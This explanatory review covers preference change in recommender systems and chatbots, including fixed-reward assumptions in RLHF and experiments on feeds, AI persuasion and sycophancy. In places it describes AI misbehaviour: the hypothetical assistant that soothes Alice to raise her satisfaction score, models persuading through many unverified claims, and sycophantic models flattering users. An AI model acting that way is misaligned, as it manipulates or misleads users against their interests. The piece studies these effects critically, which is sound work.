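# Preference change in recommender systems and chatbots, and the limits of training on a fixed reward

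## What are changing preferences, and where do training methods assume that they stay fixed?

Recommender systems (the software that picks the next video, song or post) and chatbots both depend on evidence about what people want. Developers turn that evidence into a score and train the system to maximize it. But people's preferences change with age, mood and experience, and for many people that experience now includes using the system. Research on preference change in machine learning studies the mismatch between these changing preferences, which the system itself may influence, and training methods that treat them as fixed.

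*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. Should the assistant follow her earlier instructions or her later ones? Nothing suggests that either were insincere.

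In a second version of the story, the developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health raises satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, she eats badly without guilt, and she ends up truly satisfied. When she first asked for help, she might have found this outcome horrifying.

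### What can change

A preference is a disposition to rank one option above another. Nobody observes it directly, so economists often infer it from choices ("revealed preference"), while philosophers and some social scientists ask people outright ("stated preference"). Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that both methods are flawed, because people choose with limited time and knowledge, and their answers depend on their honesty and on how the question is worded.

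Suppose Alice orders a burger after three months of salads. Her taste may have changed, so that she now ranks burgers higher and would still do so next month, when rested and well fed. Or she may have read that burgers are healthier than she thought, which would change her beliefs but not her underlying aim. She may simply be hungry or miserable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that hunger and arousal alter people's impatience and attitude to risk, and that people can plan to wait for a later reward while both options are distant, then take the immediate one when it comes within reach. Alice may also be ordering out of habit, because Friday has become burger night and she no longer thinks about the choice. Or she may not have changed at all, and the app may have moved the salads to the third screen.

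If she placed the order because of a false belief, the assistant should correct the belief. If she was hungry, it might ask again after lunch, and if her taste has really changed, perhaps it should not interfere. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call a pure change of belief a change in what a person values, and they think it debatable whether someone who declines a second breakfast has changed preferences. But methods that learn from human feedback do not separate these cases. They combine feedback from tempted or misinformed people with everyone else's into the same number. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the term *cognitive state* for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

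A change in what a person clicks does not prove that her preferences have changed, because clicks also depend on what the screen offers. Suppose a listener likes jazz better than pop. In March the service shows her five jazz tracks and five pop tracks, and in April it shows her one jazz track and nine pop tracks. She will very likely click on more pop, even though her preference for jazz has not changed. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes a feedback loop in which a system recommends popular items more often, users therefore choose them more often, and the resulting data make those items look even more popular. Clicks can also stay the same after a preference changes, as when a man who has lost interest in a channel keeps opening it every evening out of habit.

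Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that one cannot infer both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it from her behaviour alone, without assumptions about what counts as rational. For example, if Alice eats a burger, her behaviour is equally consistent with her liking burgers and choosing rationally, or with her preferring not to eat them and having lapsed.

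However, Franklin and colleagues stress that preferences and behaviour affect each other, and that people often do something first and come to like it afterwards. So the April listener may end up preferring pop, even though her clicks in April don't show that she already does.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Saying that a preference has changed assumes that it existed beforehand, which psychologists have doubted for decades. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed studies in which logically equivalent ways of asking produced systematically different answers, and concluded that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them. In the best-known cases, a person chooses option A over option B but then rates B higher on a numerical scale. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality".

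Choosing may also alter what people like. In the classic experiment, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Psychologists interpreted this as preference change for half a century before Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that noise in the first ratings could produce the same pattern without any change. Suppose someone slightly prefers a blue mug to another mug but happens to rate them the same. She will tend to choose the blue one and rate it higher the second time, because her choice and her second rating both reflect the preference that the first rating missed. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments designed to exclude this artefact and concluded that a real effect remains.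 How long it lasts is less clear. Simon et al. (2008) found that preference shifts had disappeared after a week in one experiment and within fifteen minutes in another, while Kanwal and Tran cite brain-imaging studies in which difficult choices left lasting traces.

The same doubts apply to the people whose judgements train chatbots. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants compare pairs of AI replies and pick the better one. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other reply for its accuracy, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The result makes it hard to believe that each choice came from a firm ranking the participant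 could consult, though it does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the swaps came after them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some answers express no preference at all, because people reply only because someone asked. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They still expect annotators' preferences to be stable where one reply is plainly better than another. They also list signs of a genuine preference, including that it persists over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, and predicts what the person does. These signs suggest a standard for claims that a preference has changed. One rating before and one after are weak evidence of change. The evidence would be much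 stronger if a person's ranking held steady under repeated and varied questioning, then reversed and held steady again under similar questioning.

### What a reward function is

The usual formal model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a *state*, which describes the situation: say, what a user has watched so far and what the catalogue contains. The system takes an *action*, such as showing a particular video. A transition rule gives the chance of each possible next state. A *reward function*, written R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to the step from state s, through action a, to the next state s′. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions in every state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

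R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … over however many steps the training counts.

The same reward function R appears in every term. This is harmless in a computer game, where the rules fix the score regardless of the player's opinion. But when R represents what a person wants, using the same R throughout assumes that she would score the same step in the same way on the first day and the last. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in what they call a dynamic-reward MDP, where the reward function can change. Ordinary training keeps the assumption, though it enters at different points for recommenders and chatbots.

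### The recommender's loop

In a typical recommender, a model uses a user's history to predict their response to each candidate item, such as the chance of a click or the minutes of viewing. The system ranks the candidates by that prediction and shows the top few, usually after some filtering and reshuffling for variety. The platform records whether the user clicks, watches or leaves, retrains the model on the new records, and repeats the process. Platforms rely mostly on behaviour because, as Franklin and colleagues report, systems that used people's explicit ratings predicted behaviour less well.

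A recommender system can keep updating its predictions as a user's preferences change, but its rule for counting success stays fixed. If Alice moves from salads to burgers, a food app that retrains every night will soon predict burgers. The app counts each of her orders the same way, whether she places it on the first day or after three months of looking at pictures of burgers, and whether she places it gladly or in a weak moment. Ashton and Franklin point out that once users and system have adapted to each other, one can no longer tell whether the system is serving its users very well or has changed their preferences until its service suits them. Engagement (clicks, likes, watch time) would be high in both cases.

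### From comparisons to a chatbot

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the steps. Raters see a prompt with two answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

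The standard link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, first published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers,

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's probability to about 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

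The formula depends only on r(A) and r(B), so it ignores when the rater made the comparison and what frame of mind she was in. Suppose the rater is Alice, answer A tells her to keep to her diet, and answer B orders the burger. She judges the pair forty times, choosing A all thirty times she is calm and B all ten times she is hungry. The best fit puts the probability of A at 0.75, so r(A) − r(B) is ln 3, or about 1.1. These scores describe someone who mildly favours her diet and wavers at random. They leave out the fact that Alice has a definite preference when calm and the opposite one when hungry. A chatbot that maximises these scores will give her answer A every time, even when she is hungry.

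Ghafouri and colleagues consider a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts. They think it can be defensible to train on the result as a weak preference, provided the variation comes from legitimate considerations that weigh differently in different contexts. A weak preference seems a fair summary of Alice, but it is less useful to an assistant that has to decide what to do on a particular Friday night. The reward model can recover some of the lost information because in practice it scores an answer together with its prompt. If the prompt mentions that Alice is starving, the score can depend on that, but training averages over whatever the text leaves out.

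Real reward models combine ratings from many people, who are usually not the people who will use the chatbot. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters work under instructions, time pressure and a particular cultural context. Carroll and colleagues observe that the resulting reward function mixes different people and the different cognitive states each was in while rating. More data of the same kind does not undo this mixing. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a proof that when raters disagree, a single-reward Bradley-Terry model produces a Borda-type ranking even with unlimited comparisons. Such a ranking orders answers by how often they win against the alternatives. The same argument should apply to one rater whose preferences differ from one time to another.

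Developers may not notice a problem, either. Wu swapped the two labels on a random share of comparisons before fitting reward models to them. With 10% of labels swapped, the models' accuracy at predicting preferences, the usual check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points. This shows that the check is insensitive to swapped labels, but it doesn't measure how often preferences change, because real changes in preference are not random swaps.

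Once fitted, the reward model stays fixed while the chatbot trains against it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) notes that such a model cannot adapt to other preferences without further training. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation. This method relies on the same formula and, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), has the same aggregation problem. A recommender updates its predictions as the user changes but keeps the same measure of success, whereas RLHF fixes the estimate of what people want at the time the raters made their comparisons.

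### Four separate claims

Arguments about these systems often slide between four claims:

1. People's preferences changed.
2. The system caused the change.
3. Training rewarded the system for causing it.
4. The change was bad for the person.

It takes separate evidence to show that a system changes people's preferences, that training rewards the change, and that the change is harmful. Preferences shift over a lifetime anyway, so showing causation requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system. A system can also change people by accident, in ways that training does not reward, so the claim about training requires evidence that the changed users bring a higher score. A rewarded change can also be good, and Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to build a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

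A claim of harm also needs a standard for judging whether the person is worse off, and their preferences before and after the change may provide different standards. Even if someone showed that Alice's assistant changed her preferences and that its training rewarded it for doing so, the Alice who wanted to be healthy and the Alice who enjoys her burgers could still disagree about whether she is worse off.

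## Do recommender systems change what their users want?

Suppose a video service's records show that people who receive a lot of true-crime recommendations watch more true crime every month. Researchers call this *selection* if the system identified what they already liked, and *influence* if the videos gave them a taste for true crime. Ashton and Franklin point out that the records can't show which happened. Usually both happen to some degree, because people's tastes affect what the system offers them, and what they watch may affect their tastes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) say this feedback loop is much of the reason it is hard to study how media persuade people.

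Random assignment can show whether recommendations change users' tastes. If researchers randomly choose which users receive extra true crime recommendations, the two groups start with the same tastes on average, so any systematic difference that appears later comes from the recommendations. Simulated recommenders cannot show this because their designers have to assume in advance how users' tastes respond.

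Even so, the difference may not come from a change in the users. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms worked with 28 celebrities on clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform gave these clips a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Among the users given the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

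Luo and colleagues think that the clips changed the recommender rather than making people keener on the app. They suggest that it had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When those users responded to the boosted clips, the system updated its estimate of what they liked and showed them more of the same. This explanation assumes that the users already liked celebrity content. Their feeds did move towards related content after the campaign, but they would have moved in the same direction if the clips had created a new liking. One could distinguish the two explanations by showing both groups an identical selection of videos afterwards and checking whether the treated users still picked more celebrity videos.

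### Tastes

Laboratory experiments can hold the selection fixed. Adomavicius and colleagues reported three such experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In two, participants watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards. Seeing a recommender system's predictions shifted participants' own ratings towards those predictions, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

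This is weak evidence about taste. A viewer who would have given a programme three stars may give it three and a half because the screen showed four and a half, without having enjoyed it any more or wanting to see another episode. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by the same team, treated the effect as a bias and investigated ways of displaying ratings that might weaken it. The recommender uses the rating as data whether or not it reflects enjoyment, so a system that displays its predictions will collect ratings that partly repeat them.

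*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) came closer to measuring taste over time. The study followed 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal for twelve weeks. The participants did not know or like electronic music particularly well. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded what they listened to. For the next four, each participant received a mix of electronic music every weekday, twenty in all, and was randomly assigned either highly varied or fairly uniform mixes. The mixes then stopped, and four weeks later participants answered a final round of questions about the genre.

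Porcaro and colleagues report that varied recommendations made people more open to listening to electronic music, and that recommendations weakened both the good and the bad associations they had with it. This is plausible, because music psychologists broadly accept that familiarity plays a large part in what people come to like, although experiments disagree about the details. But everyone in the study received electronic music, so the random assignment can show only what variety added, not what four weeks of recommendations did compared with none. The researchers also paid participants to answer the same questionnaire about electronic music six times, which may by itself have made them curious about it.

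The evidence on drifting tastes from the platforms is mostly observational. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) combined viewing histories donated by TikTok users with controlled user studies, and concluded that users like change and that their interests never converge. This is a problem for any system meant to learn a person's tastes once and for all. But the tastes themselves may not be changing, since someone who tires of cooking videos after forty of them and comes back a month later may simply have a steady liking for variety. The same work found that users' interactions correlated more with the videos they had recently seen than with the recommendations that followed. This could be because the feed influences users more than they influence it, or because a user is in the mood for the same thing, such as football, all evening.

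### Habits

TikTok users who score higher on an addiction questionnaire also use the app more intensively, according to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025). But heavy use may create the craving or result from it, so this correlation doesn't show whether the app changed what its users want.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded screen time. For three weeks, they paid a random group $2.50 for each hour the group cut from its use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The paid group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39% of the control group's average.

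In the first three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, about a third of the original effect. In the next three weeks, the difference was 12 minutes, or about a fifth. If use depended only on current incentives, it would have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped. The economists call this habit formation: using the apps today increases the demand for them tomorrow. We can't tell from screen time whether the participants had come to like the apps less or had just stopped reaching for their phones automatically.

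The participants correctly predicted how much less they would use the apps after the payments ended. Yet when they learned about the payments three weeks in advance, they hardly cut down before the payments began. Someone who took habits fully into account would have started breaking the habit early, and the participants' early response was only 12% of what the economists' model predicts for such a person.

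A second random treatment let people set daily time limits on their apps, most of which they could not immediately override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained them, and average use of the six kinds of app fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. These people wanted, in advance, to use the apps less than they would choose to in the moment. Combining the two results in a model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31% of use. Unlike the drop in use after the payments ended, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. It also comes from volunteers in the first months of the Covid pandemic.

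But neither treatment changed how the apps rank content. The payments changed how much people used social media, and the habit that faded might have come from the recommendations, friends' messages or having a phone within reach. The role of design now matters legally. In a 2026 brief for Brookings, the same economists point to *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the March 2026 decision that found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Measuring the effect of design would require changing it for some users, for example by turning off autoplay or altering the ranking, and testing whether their habits weaken.

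### Political attitudes

Several large experiments have varied how feeds are ranked, but they measured political attitudes rather than tastes. Some of these attitudes, such as which policy areas a person puts first, are preferences in a fairly literal sense. Others, such as whether a person thinks a criminal investigation is fair, are closer to beliefs, and a feed can change them by supplying different facts.

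In an early experiment during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. This substantially changed the political content those users saw, and they used the platforms less. But the study, published in 2023, detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Related early studies of like-minded content on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

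Liu and colleagues tested the popular idea that YouTube draws people into ever more one-sided views. They built a site that looked like YouTube and offered real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments, 8,883 Americans used it. In three experiments, participants watched an opening video and chose what to see next from four suggestions, up to four times. For some participants, two of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others three did. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy about a week before the session and immediately after it.

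The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same politics who saw balanced suggestions, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But people clicking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted screen offered more videos from one side.

Policy attitudes hardly moved. Liu and colleagues found only two effects distinguishable from zero, 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the same sample. In the fourth experiment, they didn't let people choose their videos and showed some of them a sequence that grew steadily more extreme. The effects were again limited. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who claim that algorithms polarise people, but they don't rule out effects from months of viewing or on small, susceptible groups.

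Liu and colleagues also defend the 23-minute exposure. In a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many found strong effects. But how long people watch matters less than how much the two groups' viewing differs. Over four choices, a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points comes to between a quarter and a half of one extra video, which would be unlikely to change anyone's mind about gun control. Attitudes moved more when the researchers gave moderates a liberal or a conservative opening video, which also tilted the suggestions that followed. So the videos could persuade people, and the slanted recommender may have had little effect because it barely changed what they watched. Still, short exposure can't be the whole explanation for the null results, because Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users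 in which nudges towards balanced news changed viewing but had no detectable effect on attitudes.

Larger changes to the content do seem to change users' feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 participants during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. The first group saw 91% fewer of these posts than its control group, and the second saw 23% more than its own.

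The day after the experiment, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. The group shown fewer hostile posts was 2.1 points warmer than its controls, and the group shown more was 2.5 points colder than its own. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American partisan feeling, but both confidence intervals come close to zero. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but there was no significant effect on emotions by the final survey. The researchers did not measure whether the change in warmth lasted longer than a day.

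These effects are compatible with the Facebook and Instagram results. A chronological feed can be as hostile as an algorithmic one, and a post from political opponents can be friendly or vicious. A co-author of an earlier study of echo chambers, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks changing people's ideological exposure often does little, whereas reducing animosity has a measurable effect. The same expert warns against generalising from results gathered during the most heated part of an election, among users whose feeds were already full of politics.

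### Why switching a feed off may not undo its effects

The Meta researchers took the algorithm away from people who had already been using it. If it had already changed their attitudes lastingly, removing it would have no effect. Gauthier and colleagues tested this possibility on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

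People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and became somewhat more conservative on current issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Across all the questions on policy and current news, the shift was small but statistically significant, at 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.004). People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no significant change in attitudes, even though that comparison involved about three times as many participants.

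Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did, and people newly exposed to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. Because the chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, these choices would still affect what the person saw after switching back. The researchers collected chronological feeds from some participants and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the feeds of people who had moved to the algorithm than in the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting, though relatively few participants supplied this data.

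By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a YouTube study that used automated accounts with the browsing histories of real users. Once an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, its recommendations quickly stopped reflecting that history. Accounts that people follow, however, stay in their feed until they unfollow them. This might also explain why experiments in which people stop using Facebook have found some political effects, such as reduced polarisation in 2018, since leaving the platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm.

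However, the idea that the opinions themselves persist is still an inference. Participants answered the final survey while on their assigned feeds, and nobody moved the newly exposed users back to the chronological feed to see whether their views changed back. Random assignment also doesn't remove a selection problem. X put people on the algorithmic feed by default, so those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after adjustment for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a stronger desire for control, could still explain part of it.

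Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues. That is plausible for party loyalty but less convincing for feelings about the other party, which Piccardi and colleagues changed within a week by varying how many hostile posts people saw. Those feelings more likely stayed the same because X's two feeds differed less in hostility than the feeds in that experiment did.

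Most people on a large platform have already used its algorithm for some time, so although they are the easiest to recruit, they are the least likely to show how it first affected them. A better experiment would randomise new users on the day they join, then offer everyone the same selection months later and compare what they choose.

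## Do chatbots change what their users want?

A recommender can only choose among existing videos. If a café owner watches one calling for a higher minimum wage and thinks the increase would ruin her, she can't get a reply from the video. A chatbot can ask how many people she employs and write a reply about cafés of that size. It may also remember the conversation next week, and it writes like a person who takes an interest in her. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that personalisation, memory and this human manner make the long-term risks of chatbots larger than those of earlier technologies such as recommender systems.

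So far, experiments give stronger evidence that conversation matters than that memory or personalisation does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the political opinions of British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word persuasive message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Giving the models information about the person, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it, increased the shift by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

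*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial in which some participants, chosen at random, talked to a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed the chatbot's memory, but it made little difference to most outcomes.

Chatbots are also easier to experiment on than feeds. Researchers can change an existing model's instructions and randomly assign people to different versions without a platform's cooperation. As a result, there is now a fair amount of causal evidence, though much of it concerns opinions, intentions or attachment rather than lasting preferences.

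### Persuasion and how long it lasts

The 2025 persuasion experiments involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

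This is much more than the slanted YouTube suggestions did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't show that chatbots persuade better than videos do. Those suggestions barely changed what people watched, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who got a one-sided argument with people who got none. They also instructed their models to persuade. Their results show what a chatbot can do when somebody wants it to change minds, but are much weaker evidence of what happens when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet.

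Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, who chose the questions and had three weeks' notice. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

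The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. Their replies averaged about 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made a model write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

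This suggests that the conversations worked largely by changing what people believed. Someone who hears thirty figures about the benefits of a policy and then supports it may value exactly what she valued before, like Alice after reading that burgers are healthy. Researchers could test this by correcting the false claims afterwards and asking for her opinion again. If she goes back to opposing the policy, the conversation misinformed her without changing what she wants.

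Many of these effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the newer experiments in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

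An average change of 1.9 points could mean that a few people changed their minds for good or that many people moved very slightly. Either way, most of the change the researchers measured straight after the conversation was temporary. The remaining effect is still notable because it came from a single conversation of about 14 minutes, and a chatbot with a consistent slant could return to the subject every week. The follow-up measured opinions after months without further persuasion, so it doesn't show what regular repetition would do.

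The last of the 2026 experiments measured an action, which was how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to a model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model raised it by 21. When the same people made a new decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The model had persuaded people to give, but there is no sign that it made them want to give more in the long term.

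### Flattering advice

People also ask chatbots about their own lives, and the models' answers tend towards *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

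Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger. Telling participants that the reply came from a human made no significant difference.

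Part of the gap in the imagined disputes may come from the comparison reply, which agreed with the forum that the person was wrong. The experiments therefore compared flattery with criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with a neutral chatbot instead. Among its 1,099 participants, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the results don't conflict directly, but they leave open how much effect flattery has beyond sparing people criticism.

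Cheng and colleagues measured a judgement and an intention immediately after a single exposure. A woman who thinks she did nothing wrong will be less willing to apologise, even if the friendship matters to her as much as ever. The experiments show that flattering advice can change what people plan to do, but not that it causes a lasting change in what they want.

Participants liked the advice that swayed them. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But each participant saw only one kind of advice, so nobody chose between sycophantic advice and an alternative.

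Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that questioned their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. The participants probably liked agreement before the experiment, since three turns of conversation are unlikely to have created that preference. The preference matters here because developers also train chatbots on users' approval.

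People also act on chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. They don't follow it blindly, as it also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Someone can take advice to change jobs without wanting anything new from a job, though the new job may change their preferences even if the conversation didn't.

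### Choosing the chatbot over friends

The longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to measuring a preference. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical support could do harm. Each week, participants said how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from the people close to them.

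People usually favoured advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot, but the sycophantic chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. The two groups were ranking different chatbots, so their preferences between sources of advice could differ without any change in what they wanted from advice. Similarly, diners given a good restaurant will be keener to eat out than diners given a mediocre one, even if their tastes haven't changed. The difference between the groups appeared early in the three weeks and then persisted, which fits this explanation better than a slowly growing preference. Asking both groups about the same chatbot at the end would have distinguished the two explanations.

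Another result from the same trial avoids this problem because it concerns the participants' ordinary lives. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, the chatbot changed how people evaluate the same conversations, which Carroll and colleagues would count as a change in cognitive state. However, the difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory. They also detected no effect on how well participants felt other people understood them, which one might expect to fall if their standards had risen.

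### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking* something, which means enjoying it, from *wanting* it, which means being driven to seek it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play more each month while enjoying it less. This is a problem for a system that learns from behaviour, because clicks and minutes of use may rise with wanting even as liking falls.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether chatbots can separate the two. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that made its replies more *relationship-seeking*, with more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and apparent interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern as the model wrote, producing five versions that ranged from very warm to cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. Participants talked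 to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal and emotional matters or politics.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions, and half from people growing to like the cold ones. Ratings from a first conversation would therefore overstate how much more people enjoy a warm chatbot than a cold one after a month. Warmth made no difference to how helpful people found the chatbot at any stage.

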